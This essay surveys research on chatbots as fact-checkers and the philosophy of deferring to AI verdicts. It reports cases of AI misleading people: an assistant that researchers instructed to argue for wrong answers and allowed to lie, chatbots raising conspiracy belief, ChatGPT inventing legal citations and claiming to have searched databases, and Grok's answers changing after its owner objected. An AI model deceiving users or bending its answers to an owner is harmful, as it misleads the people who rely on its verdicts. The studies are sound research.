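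There is also good evidence that Grok doesn't simply repeat Musk's opinions. In February 2025 Musk posted a screenshot in which Grok 3 called the news site The Information "garbage". CJR's *On Musk, Grok, and the Press* reports that when NBC News tried similar questions, Grok repeatedly described the site as well regarded. Musk openly supported the far-right AfD before that month's German election, but a Reuters Institute test before the vote found that Grok 2 relied mostly on official websites and mainstream news organisations.

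Koch and Posztos looked for favouritism more directly. They compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. Grokipedia had shifted the first group's biographies right by 0.172 and the second group's by 0.156. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out a large extra bias.

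So Musk's control is incomplete. But Grok's answers on political violence and on the greatest threat to the West changed after he objected to them and promised a fix. Grok's past answers contradicting Musk are therefore weak evidence that it will keep contradicting him on a question he cares about. People who choose a chatbot partly for its politics may not mind, but their opponents have good reason to reject its verdict.

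### Rules at other companies and in government

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for their chatbots, in the Model Spec and Claude's constitution respectively. Both companies test for political bias. OpenAI grades answers to about 500 prompts, written in five versions with different slants. Anthropic gives the model paired prompts that ask for opposing positions and checks whether it treats them even-handedly. In both tests, each conversation is a single question and answer, so the tests can miss a chatbot that changes its answers as it learns about the user.

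Timoneda's experiment was designed to detect this. GPT took a position on abortion in 93 percent of its answers, averaging 8.4 with strong liberals and 4.8 with strong conservatives. Claude answered strong conservatives 35 percent of the time and almost never answered anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they aim for neutrality, but only Google's Gemma treated all users alike on this question, by refusing to answer any of them.

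In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Vendors may meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing documents such as their system prompts. That would reveal little about a slant that came from training, and the order doesn't cover what Grok tells people on X.

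## What a chatbot's verdict does to belief

When a chatbot answers that Rome is further north than New York, Ben can come to believe it, stop arguing with Ana, and learn why he was wrong (winter temperature is a poor guide to latitude). People often confuse these outcomes because they can happen together at a dinner table. But Ben can also drop the subject while privately sure he is right, or believe the answer without knowing why it is true.

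Nearly all the experiments measure belief, and the most useful ones measure discernment, which is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. Someone who believes 60 percent of true headlines and 30 percent of false ones has a discernment of 30 percentage points. A chatbot that made people doubt everything would lower belief in false headlines without improving discernment.

### ChatGPT as a fact-checker in 2023

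In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. Another group also saw ChatGPT's answer about whether each claim was likely to be true. The model, GPT-3.5, identified 90 percent of the false headlines but did badly on the true ones.

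| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Discernment did not improve. It was 4.5 points lower among people who saw ChatGPT's answers than in the control group, a difference small enough to be chance. The eighteen correct "false" verdicts had no significant effect on belief, but some of the other answers did harm. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. Averaged over the 20 headlines of each kind, these changes alone alter discernment by

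(4/20) × (−12.75) − (2/20) × 9.12 ≈ −3.5 points,

which is most of the total. ChatGPT's unsure answers often contained phrases such as "It is possible that", and a reader may take that as mild support. With only two headlines in this group, though, the rise in belief may have had more to do with those particular stories.

Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, but their comparison with ChatGPT's was uneven. The human fact-checks were always right, opened with a clear verdict and told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the responses to these fact-checks a year after the rest. They didn't tell participants that people had written them, so the result doesn't show that readers trust humans more than AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT wasn't much use. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, put ChatGPT's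 accuracy at 52 percent, counting "unsure" as wrong.

Another group could choose whether to open ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who opened the answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. People may have opened the answers mainly for headlines they already believed, perhaps hoping for confirmation, so this gap doesn't show that the verdicts increased belief.

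### Better verdicts, larger effects

Renault and colleagues report a much more favourable result in *@Grok Is This True?*. In a preregistered survey experiment, they showed fact-checks by language models to 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. For comparison, Glauser describes an experiment with over 14,000 Americans in which professional warning labels reduced belief in false information by nearly 28 percent.

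The most obvious reason for the difference is that chatbots improved. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web. The chatbot labelled 80 to 91 percent of headlines correctly, depending on the version and on whether the headlines were true. In two studies with a total of 705 Americans, each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, asked the chatbot about each one, and rated their trust again. The table shows the average change in trust.

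| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People moved towards the chatbot's verdict whether or not it was right. When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true.

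These figures allow an estimate of how much the chatbot's accuracy matters. Suppose a chatbot is right about 90 percent of true headlines and 90 percent of false ones, and wrong about the rest. With the changes from Study 1, trust in true headlines would rise by 0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96 ≈ 0.74, and trust in false ones would fall by 0.9 × 0.78 − 0.1 × 0.45 ≈ 0.66. The gap would widen by 1.40 points.

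Now give the chatbot ChatGPT's record from 2023. Trust in true headlines changes by

0.15 × 0.93 − 0.65 × 0.63 − 0.20 × 0.96 ≈ −0.46,

and trust in false ones falls by 0.90 × 0.78 + 0.10 × 0.49 ≈ 0.75, so the gap widens by only 0.29. With the changes from Study 2, the improvement shrinks less, from 1.62 to 0.91. People could therefore have responded to verdicts in much the same way in 2023 and still gained far less from them.

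Accuracy is probably not the whole explanation. DeVerna's participants read a fixed text and answered yes or no, while participants in the newer experiment, by He and colleagues, had to ask the chatbot at least one question. The newer experiment had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. People who have just received a verdict may feel expected to change their rating, which would make the effects look larger than they are.

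### When people know which chatbot is answering

Republicans and Democrats split over fact-checks from Grok, but no such split appeared when Renault and colleagues named Perplexity as the source. Grok's owner is famous and openly political, and Perplexity has no comparable reputation, so people may have inferred the verdict's political leaning from the name alone.

Political slant mattered much less in the experiments by He and colleagues. They built a left-leaning chatbot that searched outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and a right-leaning one that searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both changed how much participants trusted headlines, even when the participants had opposing politics. The main exception was that participants' trust in true headlines from the opposing side rose less when that side's chatbot confirmed them. When participants could choose, 89 percent of liberals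 picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Politics seems to have affected which chatbot people chose more than whether they believed its answer. However, both chatbots also had to cite fact-checking sites where possible, so neither was as partisan as its list of outlets suggests.

A chatbot's reputation can be changed without changing its answers. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. Before the conversation, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

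Without a warning about ChatGPT's bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86, or 28 percent less. The share of firm believers who completely reversed their view was 34 percent without a warning and 22 percent with the strongest one. People who got the strongest warning wrote and argued more rather than disengaging. A reputation for bias therefore considerably reduced ChatGPT's influence but left most of it intact. The misconceptions were views that most academic economists reject, which is a less certain standard than the one for geographical facts.

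Some people may prefer an AI fact-checker to a human one. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann (2025) recruited 1,450 Republicans to use a simulated social media feed. The posts endorsed real statements by President Trump, most of them false, and some posts carried a fact-checking label. Labels attributed to AI reliably reduced engagement with false posts, while labels from independent fact-checkers did not. She suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased. This preference may be recent, since a 2020 study she cites found that AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information.

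Labels of all kinds together had a small effect, reducing engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5 percent. Engagement is also a poor measure of belief, because Hegemann counted reactions, comments and reposts alike. A Republican who commented "this is wrong" under a false post would have counted as engaging with it, while one who believed the post but scrolled past would not.

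### Do the arguments persuade, or the source?

A chatbot that only says "false" relies on the reader's trust, but in a conversation it can also give reasons. In the best-known test of such conversations, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot try to talk 2,190 Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 20 percent on average and stayed lower for at least two months, according to the Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. A fact-check of a sample of the chatbot's claims rated 99 percent of them true.

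If people listened because they think of a machine as impartial, the effect should shrink when they believe they are talking to a person. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or some other belief that experts reject. Everyone talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some people it was an AI and others it was an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two labels.

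Not everyone who was told they were talking to an expert believed it. In this group, 45 percent later described a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding the people who suspected an AI did not change the result.

The arguments themselves seem to matter a great deal. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. The chatbot still reduced belief when it was brief, when it said it wanted to change the person's mind, and when it offered information without trying to persuade. It failed only when the researchers told it to persuade people without giving counterevidence.

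But a later experiment found that the label can matter. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), participants debated a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a person. The researchers presented this supposed person as a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and participants rated it as more neutral than the AI.

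Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and sceptical people may also be harder to persuade. This probably isn't enough to explain the gap. About 180 people remained in the human-label group, so if the 87 had moved only as much as people in the AI-label group, the gap would shrink from 5.9 points to about 4.0 (5.9 × 180/267). Ballot and colleagues suggest instead that people are more wary of AI on health, and that chatbots' reputation has worsened. Neither experiment supports the idea that chatbots persuade because people think machines are impartial.

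Arguments can also persuade people of something false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had an AI assistant recommend wrong answers to questions that participants had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent. When the assistant only stated its answer, 17 percent of participants switched to it. When it could argue in a conversation, 42 percent did. The researchers estimate that about 3 percent would have switched by chance.

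Asking for reasons therefore does not protect a person from a wrong verdict. In a 2026 study by Costello and others, cited by He and colleagues, language models were "as effective at increasing conspiracy belief as decreasing it". Ana and Ben can check the latitudes in the chatbot's answer against an atlas, but a fluent explanation of a subject that neither of them knows is much harder to check.

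### Following a chatbot that is wrong

Jones and colleagues ran experiments to test whether people learn to distrust a chatbot after it has misled them a few times. They gave people two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and each participant discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. They used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants now relied on the assistant.

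The table gives the results of the experiment in which the assistant, in its fifth conversation, argued against a correct answer that the participant was confident about.

| | Persuaded by an assistant that had been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers revealed the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Researchers did not reveal them | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. People learned whom to trust only when somebody told them the correct answers. Nobody tells Ana and Ben whether the phone's answer was right, so they are in the same position as the people in the bottom row.

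In the first conversation, before the assistant had any record, it won people over in 84 percent of disagreements when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong (both figures combine two experiments). The assistant was therefore less persuasive when it was wrong, at least on questions where people already had firm views, but on questions they were unsure about, it was just as persuasive either way.

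Jones and colleagues instructed the assistant to persuade, allowed it to lie, and asked participants not to look anything up. An ordinary chatbot doesn't set out to mislead, and its user can open another page. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people accept mistakes in everyday use. The participants' failure to notice a bad record is more likely to carry over, because a mistake can be as fluent as a lie.

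The same researchers compared AI advisers with human ones and found that the AI won agreement in 83 percent of conversations and the humans in 65 percent. The humans were other participants assigned a side to argue, so the comparison doesn't cover professional fact-checkers. In the final conversation, the humans' success rate was 33 percent when their side was false and 65 percent when it was true, while the AI's was 63 and 78 percent. A false claim may therefore be harder to spot when a chatbot argues for it than when a friend does.

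People also follow wrong answers when consulting a chatbot is optional. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* calls adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." In their experiments, participants could consult a chatbot while solving problems, and the researchers controlled whether it was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people who opened the chat in the first experiment followed correct advice over 90 percent of the time and incorrect advice about 80 percent of the time. People working alone got about 46 percent of the problems right. Accuracy rose to 71 percent when the chatbot was right and fell to about 31 percent when it was wrong.

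This is bad judgment, but it needn't make people less accurate overall. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, having access to it raises accuracy when

71*p* + 31(1 − *p*) > 46, which gives *p* > 0.375.

So even a chatbot that was wrong more than half the time would have helped these participants on average, because they did so poorly alone. People who get 65 percent right alone, and who respond to the chatbot in the same way, would need one that is right at least 85 percent of the time to benefit. The chatbot also made participants more confident, even when it was wrong. Like the statistics learners who missed most of a chatbot's errors, they had little sense of which answers to doubt. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more, and those who enjoyed thinking less, deferred to the chatbot most.

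### Ending the argument and knowing why

There is good evidence that people often believe a chatbot's verdict, but almost none on whether the verdict ends an argument. In nearly all these experiments, participants took part alone and had nobody to concede to. The closest evidence is from Caramancion, who found that people who corrected posts on X through Grok avoided the insults that other correctors often got. But he didn't record whether the person who had posted the false claim accepted the correction, and a lack of reply doesn't show that they did.

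A verdict might prolong a dispute. The people whom DiGiuseppe and Robison warned about bias argued harder with ChatGPT, and they might have argued just as hard with a friend who quoted it. To test this, researchers could pair people who disagree about a fact and let half the pairs consult a chatbot. They would need to record both whether each pair stopped arguing and what each person privately believed afterwards, because people may concede out of politeness without changing their minds.

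There is also little evidence that people learn why an answer is right. The fall in conspiracy beliefs lasted two months, perhaps because people remembered the arguments, but they may have remembered only the conclusion. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received tailored replies from a chatbot moved further towards the truth than a control group and were more likely to say they felt better informed. Feeling better informed is weak evidence of understanding, since Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident even when the chatbot had misled them.

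A better test would use a new question that depends on the same reason. A week after the dinner, someone could ask Ben whether Paris or Montreal is further north. Paris is, by more than three degrees, although Montreal has far colder winters. If Ben says Montreal, he has learned only where Rome is and will keep making the same mistake about other cities.

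## When a chatbot's verdict deserves acceptance

People often believe a chatbot's verdict whether or not it is right, so we still need to explain when they should believe it. Ben gave up his view about Rome and New York because the answer on a phone contradicted it. He had a reason for his view, New York's colder winters, and he knew very little about how the phone got its answer. Whether he should have changed his mind depends on what kind of source a chatbot is and how much weight its answer deserves against his opinion and Ana's.

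### Can a chatbot testify?

If a friend from Rome had given Ben the answer, it would have been ordinary testimony. Ben got his answer from a phone, and Freiman calls this AI-testimony. The category grew out of earlier work with Boaz Miller, in which they called a machine's statements "quasi-testimony". Freiman recalls that they treated machines differently because machines couldn't understand puns or cynicism, answer an out-of-context question skilfully, or notice small errors that people catch at once. Current chatbots are much better at all of this, but on most accounts a chatbot neither believes what it tells you nor vouches for it, which is a more lasting reason for the "quasi".

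Belief matters because ordinary testimony relies on it. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus says that when a student tells him they are from Vermont, he believes it because he assumes the student knows where they are from and is being sincere. A speaker with no beliefs can be neither sincere nor insincere. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the same objection, that language models follow transitions between words instead of forming beliefs about the world. Their users can feel they know something without having judged it.

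*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) describes an influential account of testimony on which a person who tells you something vouches for its truth, as if adding "Take my word for it!" You then don't have to check, and you can refer anyone who challenges you back to the speaker. If someone challenges Ben tomorrow, the friend from Rome will have to defend her claim or withdraw it, whereas a chatbot will only generate a new reply, which may agree with the challenger.

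The usual answer to both objections is that Ben wants to know which city is further north, so he only needs a source whose answers are usually true. Magnus himself believes an online shop when its website lists a product as out of stock, although the website has no beliefs. The usual answer is correct, but Ben then needs some idea of how often the chatbot is right. Most people have a rough idea of how often a shop's stock list is wrong, whereas Ben has no idea how often the chatbot is.

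Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis in philosophy, doubts that new categories such as AI-testimony help us decide when to accept a chatbot's verdict. They can also leave out cases that matter. Bell imagines a student who has several chatbots write an essay, picks one version and hands it in. The professor recognizes the fraud but still learns something about Soviet media from the essay. The essay may not count as AI-testimony, because a human chose the text.

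Bell suggests treating a chatbot like a human testifier, unless the question depends on a difference between the two. A layperson choosing between two experts can look at their records, whether other experts agree, and signs of bias. The same checks work for choosing between Grok and Perplexity. With this approach, Ben knows what to find out, which is more useful to him than a new name for the phone's answer.

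### Can a chatbot be an authority?

An authority has to be more than a believable source. Jäger requires a substantial advantage over the person relying on it, so someone who is right 80 percent of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. On the traditional view, the advantage is knowing or understanding more. That seems to exclude chatbots, since knowledge requires belief and chatbots don't appear to have beliefs.

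The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that chatbots can still be authorities because people's relationships with them closely resemble those between novices and experts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, lists the three options Hauswald considers: deny that chatbots are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority. Hauswald chooses the third. On his account, you defer to a chatbot when you treat its outputs as indicators of the truth strong enough to determine what you believe. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably connected to the truth.

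Bell objects that Hauswald's definition would make a tree's rings an authority on its age. That does sound odd, but anyone who wants to know the tree's age should still rely on the rings, whatever we call them. A more practical difficulty is that a chatbot, unlike tree rings, answers questions on almost any subject. It can be reliable about latitudes but unreliable about where this morning's video comes from, so the definition has to apply subject by subject.

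Mizrahi gives two arguments against Hauswald. The first uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", which is talk produced without concern for whether it is true. Mizrahi argues that if chatbots produce bullshit, they don't deserve the respect we give to authorities. Hauswald replied in early 2026 in the journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, under the title "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" Hauswald's question is fair, since a thermometer is usually right without any concern for the truth.

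Mizrahi's second argument is that a chatbot is not an authority because it can't take responsibility for its outputs or be held accountable for them. A pharmacist who gives bad advice can lose her licence, which gives her a motive to check. But how often she is right already reflects the benefit of that motive. If Ben knew that a chatbot was right just as often, the pharmacist's accountability would give him no further reason to believe her over the chatbot on any given question.

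It would give him a reason to expect her to be as careful next year. A record covers only past performance, and xAI has changed Grok's instructions overnight without telling its users. Freiman would hold the people and institutions behind a chatbot responsible, but so many of them contribute to an answer that it is hard to say who should be blamed for a false one. Mizrahi's argument therefore shows why a chatbot's good record can go out of date faster than a pharmacist's, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can't be an authority.

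Other philosophers separate authority from expertise. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, but that a person who uses such a system well can form a hybrid with it that is both an expert and an authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, hold that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert. Their view fits Ben's case best. The phone is not an expert on geography, but it is an authority for him on latitudes if it is right about them much more often than he is and he has good grounds for thinking so.

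### Five ways to judge a source

Fallis tried to answer Magnus's worries about Wikipedia. Magnus now argues that five of the usual ways of getting such grounds fail with chatbots. His examples date from 2023 and involve a version of ChatGPT that couldn't look anything up, so some of his premises no longer hold for chatbots that can.

People often accept a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be one, because it has a model of what people write but no independent connection to the world they write about. He compares it to a program trained on everything people have written about chess, which might answer a move with an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. However, researchers found that a language model trained only on records of the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot has also learned from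 discussions of Shakespeare's *Othello*, which could interfere with how it plays the game.

Magnus's most practical example is a 2023 case in which a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had told one of them that the decisions were in legal databases, which it could not search. This part of his argument depends on the lack of retrieval, because he says that citing a source properly means consulting it, and a chatbot with retrieval does that. It can still misreport what it finds, as Grok did when it matched the Minab video to an old NBC broadcast, but the user can open the link and check. The claim that a chatbot has no concern for truth still holds, since fetching a page doesn't give it one, but that claim is about sincerity, not how often the answers are right.

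A second method is to judge by style, which can work for people because someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics. A chatbot's fluency isn't evidence that it knows the subject, even when it can retrieve sources.

The third method is to ask whether the answer is plausible. Magnus says this still works for rejecting absurd answers. ChatGPT once told him that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the name alone shows is wrong. But plausibility is a poor reason to accept an answer, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish a guess from an assertion as a sincere person would. Whether a chatbot makes that distinction depends more on its training than on retrieval. The best current models decline to answer some difficult questions, and if they would have got most of those wrong, the answers they do give deserve more trust.

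Magnus calls the fourth method calibration. You ask a source about things you already know, and if it does well, you trust it on related things you don't know. This works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where yours did. But ChatGPT gave Magnus fairly good answers about a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and terrible ones about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, whose name appears in only a handful of papers. A chatbot with retrieval could find those papers, so this example is partly out of date.

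Calibration is still a weak test. If Ana asks about ten pairs of cities and gets ten right answers, the chatbot could easily have an error rate of 20 percent, because a chatbot with that error rate would get all ten right about one time in nine (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). Even a hundred right answers about cities wouldn't help her judge what it says about a video posted an hour ago.

The last method is sampling, or believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus says that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that someone who also consults traditional sources doesn't need the chatbot. A chatbot with retrieval is useful here because it can find those sources and link to them. But retrieval doesn't make chatbots independent of one another, since they may all retrieve the same pages.

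Magnus says nobody should trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly, but he doesn't conclude that chatbots can never be trusted. He doubts that a single accuracy figure would be such a reason, because accuracy varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording, and changes with each update. Grok's record supports him, since Grok did very well on questions from published BBC stories and badly on the Minab video. A figure for one narrow kind of question is much more useful. If Ben knew that this chatbot answers settled geography questions correctly nine times in ten, and he and Ana had asked a neutral question, he would have a reason he could explain.

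### Replacing your reasons or weighing them

Suppose Ben does know this, and that he gets such questions right only 70 percent of the time himself. On the preemption view, he should set aside his own thought about the winters. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, writes that the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons on the question and "is not simply added to them". She modelled this on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. For example, a driver at a red light doesn't weigh the light against her own view of the traffic.

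On Zagzebski's account, Ben's deference is justified if he conscientiously judges that he is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by trying to work out the answer himself. Her account is about deference to people, who hold beliefs. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) adapts it to machines by replacing the authority's belief with the system's output.

Lange also sets out the main argument for preemption, which relies on the authority's track record. If a source is right more often than you are, any compromise between its answer and yours risks making you less accurate. With two possible answers and independent errors, Ben and the chatbot disagree when exactly one of them is right:

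- chatbot right, Ben wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
- chatbot wrong, Ben right: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

If Ben always follows the chatbot, he is right 90 percent of the time. If he sticks to his own answer in a random fifth of their disagreements, his accuracy falls by 0.2 × (0.27 − 0.07) = 0.04, to 86 percent.

On the total evidence view, Ben should weigh the chatbot's verdict together with his own reasons. On the same figures, when he and the chatbot disagree, the chatbot is right in 79 percent of cases (0.27/0.34). When they agree, they are right in 95 percent (0.63/0.66). If Ben discards his own opinion, he will be 90 percent confident in both situations, which is too confident when they disagree and not confident enough when they agree. The track-record argument is therefore correct about which answer he should choose, but it doesn't establish how confident he should be in that answer.

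Defenders of preemption can reply that people are bad at weighing an authority's opinion against their own, because they overrate their own. They also allow exceptions. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower version of the thesis that lets a person rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. Jäger repeats Zagzebski's example of a doctor whose advice has always been sensible but who now tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, at which point the patient should stop treating her as an authority.

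Jäger also reports the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's proposal for how laypeople can recognise such cases without knowing the subject. They can notice that other authorities disagree, that the authority has made a logical mistake, or that the claim conflicts with what is known in another field. These exceptions make preemption much more reasonable, but applying any of them requires laypeople to use their own judgment, which preemption was supposed to set aside.

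### The odds when Ana and Ben disagree

At dinner there are two people's opinions to consider as well as the chatbot's. Assume that both answers were equally likely before anyone spoke, that Ana and Ben are each right 70 percent of the time and the chatbot 90 percent, and that their errors are independent. Ana says Rome, Ben says New York, and the chatbot agrees with Ana. The probability of getting these three answers is

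- if Rome is further north: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.189
- if New York is further north: 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021

The probability that Ana's claim is true is therefore 0.189/0.210, or 90 percent. Her opinion and Ben's cancel out, so this equals the chatbot's accuracy. Under both views, it makes sense here to believe the chatbot with 90 percent confidence.

Now suppose that Ben is an expert who is right 97 percent of the time. The probabilities become

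- if Rome is further north: 0.7 × 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.0189
- if New York is further north: 0.3 × 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.0291

and Ana's claim is only 0.0189/0.0480, or about 39 percent, likely. The chatbot is much more reliable than Ana, and it agrees with her, but both of them should still lean towards Ben's answer. In this case that would be a mistake, since Rome really is further north. Ben gets 3 questions in 100 wrong and this is one of them, but nobody at the table could tell from the three answers alone.

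On the preemption view, Ben has no reason to defer to the chatbot, because he is more reliable than it is and so it is not an authority for him. For Ana, both Ben and the chatbot are authorities. If she follows Ben, the more reliable of the two, and discards everything else, she will think there is a 3 percent chance that Rome is further north. On the total evidence view, both Ana and Ben should put that chance at 39 percent and check an atlas.

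The independence assumption matters too. Suppose Ana once read the web page from which the chatbot learned its answer. Pages of that kind are right 90 percent of the time, the chatbot repeats the page exactly, and Ana remembers it correctly 75 percent of the time. She is then right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70 percent of the time, as before. But once we have the chatbot's answer, her memory of the page adds no evidence. That leaves the chatbot's odds of 9:1 for Rome and Ben's odds of 7:3 against it, which combine to 27:7 for Rome, a probability of 79 percent. If Ben is the expert, the combined odds for Rome are 27:97, or 22 percent.

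The table shows how likely it is that Rome is further north, according to each view.

| Ben's accuracy | Ana and the chatbot's sources | Preemption (most reliable source only) | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Independent | 90% | 90% |
| 70% | Same page | 90% | 79% |
| 97% | Independent | 3% | 39% |
| 97% | Same page | 3% | 22% |

A defender of preemption doesn't have to accept the 3 percent. Ana could drop only her own opinion and weigh her two authorities against each other, which gives 22 percent whether or not she and the chatbot share a source. If they do share one, 22 percent is exactly right, while weighing all the opinions, including her own, as if they were independent would give 39 percent. People rarely remember where they learned a fact, so they often can't tell whether a chatbot is independently confirming their opinion or repeating the source they got it from, and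 setting their own opinion aside prevents them from counting that source twice.

The views usually lead to the same answer. If the sources are independent, Ana and the chatbot together outweigh Ben, the expert, only when she is right more than about 78 percent of the time. At 80 percent, weighing all three opinions would give the right answer in 97.2 percent of cases, compared with 97 percent for always following Ben. The difference in confidence matters much more, because it affects whether Ana and Ben should keep looking.

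### Lange's four conditions

Lange thinks the familiar objections to preemption are more serious when the authority is a machine. Users who know that a system is usually right may assume it has already considered whatever they know, even when it hasn't. A machine also gives few signs, such as hesitation, that it is failing, so people who rely on it may never notice its mistakes. It may also give no reasons, so a doctor who follows a diagnostic system without knowing what it picked up on the scan has given up her own reasoning without getting other reasons to replace it.

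The last objection applies less to chatbots than to diagnostic systems, because a chatbot can give Ben the reasons for its verdict, in this case both latitudes. However, those reasons help him only if he checks them.

Lange's alternative is to defer by default, and to withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
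- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- You have reasons of your own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The third condition applies to Leila, whose teacher contradicted the chatbot about window glass, and to anyone at dinner with the expert version of Ben. The fourth covers fewer cases than it seems to. Ben's thought about the winters doesn't meet it, because comparisons of the two climates are common in the text that models learn from. Someone would meet it if they knew that the conversation was about Rome in Georgia, or if they had seen this morning that a shop is closed when the chatbot says it is open.

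The first condition is hard to apply to a chatbot, because it will answer questions on almost any subject without indicating which ones it has a good record on. Lange accepts that few current AI systems qualify as authorities and names specialised medical imaging as one of the closest cases. Users of a general chatbot have to decide for themselves which subjects to trust it on, for instance geography but not breaking news.

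Although Lange presents this as a total evidence view, it works more like preemption with exceptions. If none of the conditions applies, the user defers. Ben would then be 90 percent confident in a case where weighing his own opinion gives 79 percent. The rule is easy to follow because nobody has to calculate anything, but people have to decide when an exception applies, and they may decide badly. If Ben believes he is right 97 percent of the time when the true figure is 70, he will invoke the third condition and give Rome a 39 percent chance when he should give it 90.

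### Disagreement between equals

Before the chatbot answers, Ana and Ben are what philosophers call epistemic peers, roughly equal in knowledge and competence on the question. David Christensen gave the best-known example in 2007. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argued that both should become much less confident. In the same year, Adam Elga argued similarly that a peer's opinion deserves as much weight as your own. On this view, Ana should drop from 70 percent confident to 50 when she hears Ben's answer.

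Thomas Kelly had argued against this in 2005. If one friend added correctly, the figures on the bill support her answer, and they support it just as well after the other friend makes a mistake. The two opinions may cancel out, but the figures are still evidence. But the friend who made the mistake will feel equally sure that the figures support his answer, so both will think they are following the advice to hold firm if you reasoned correctly.

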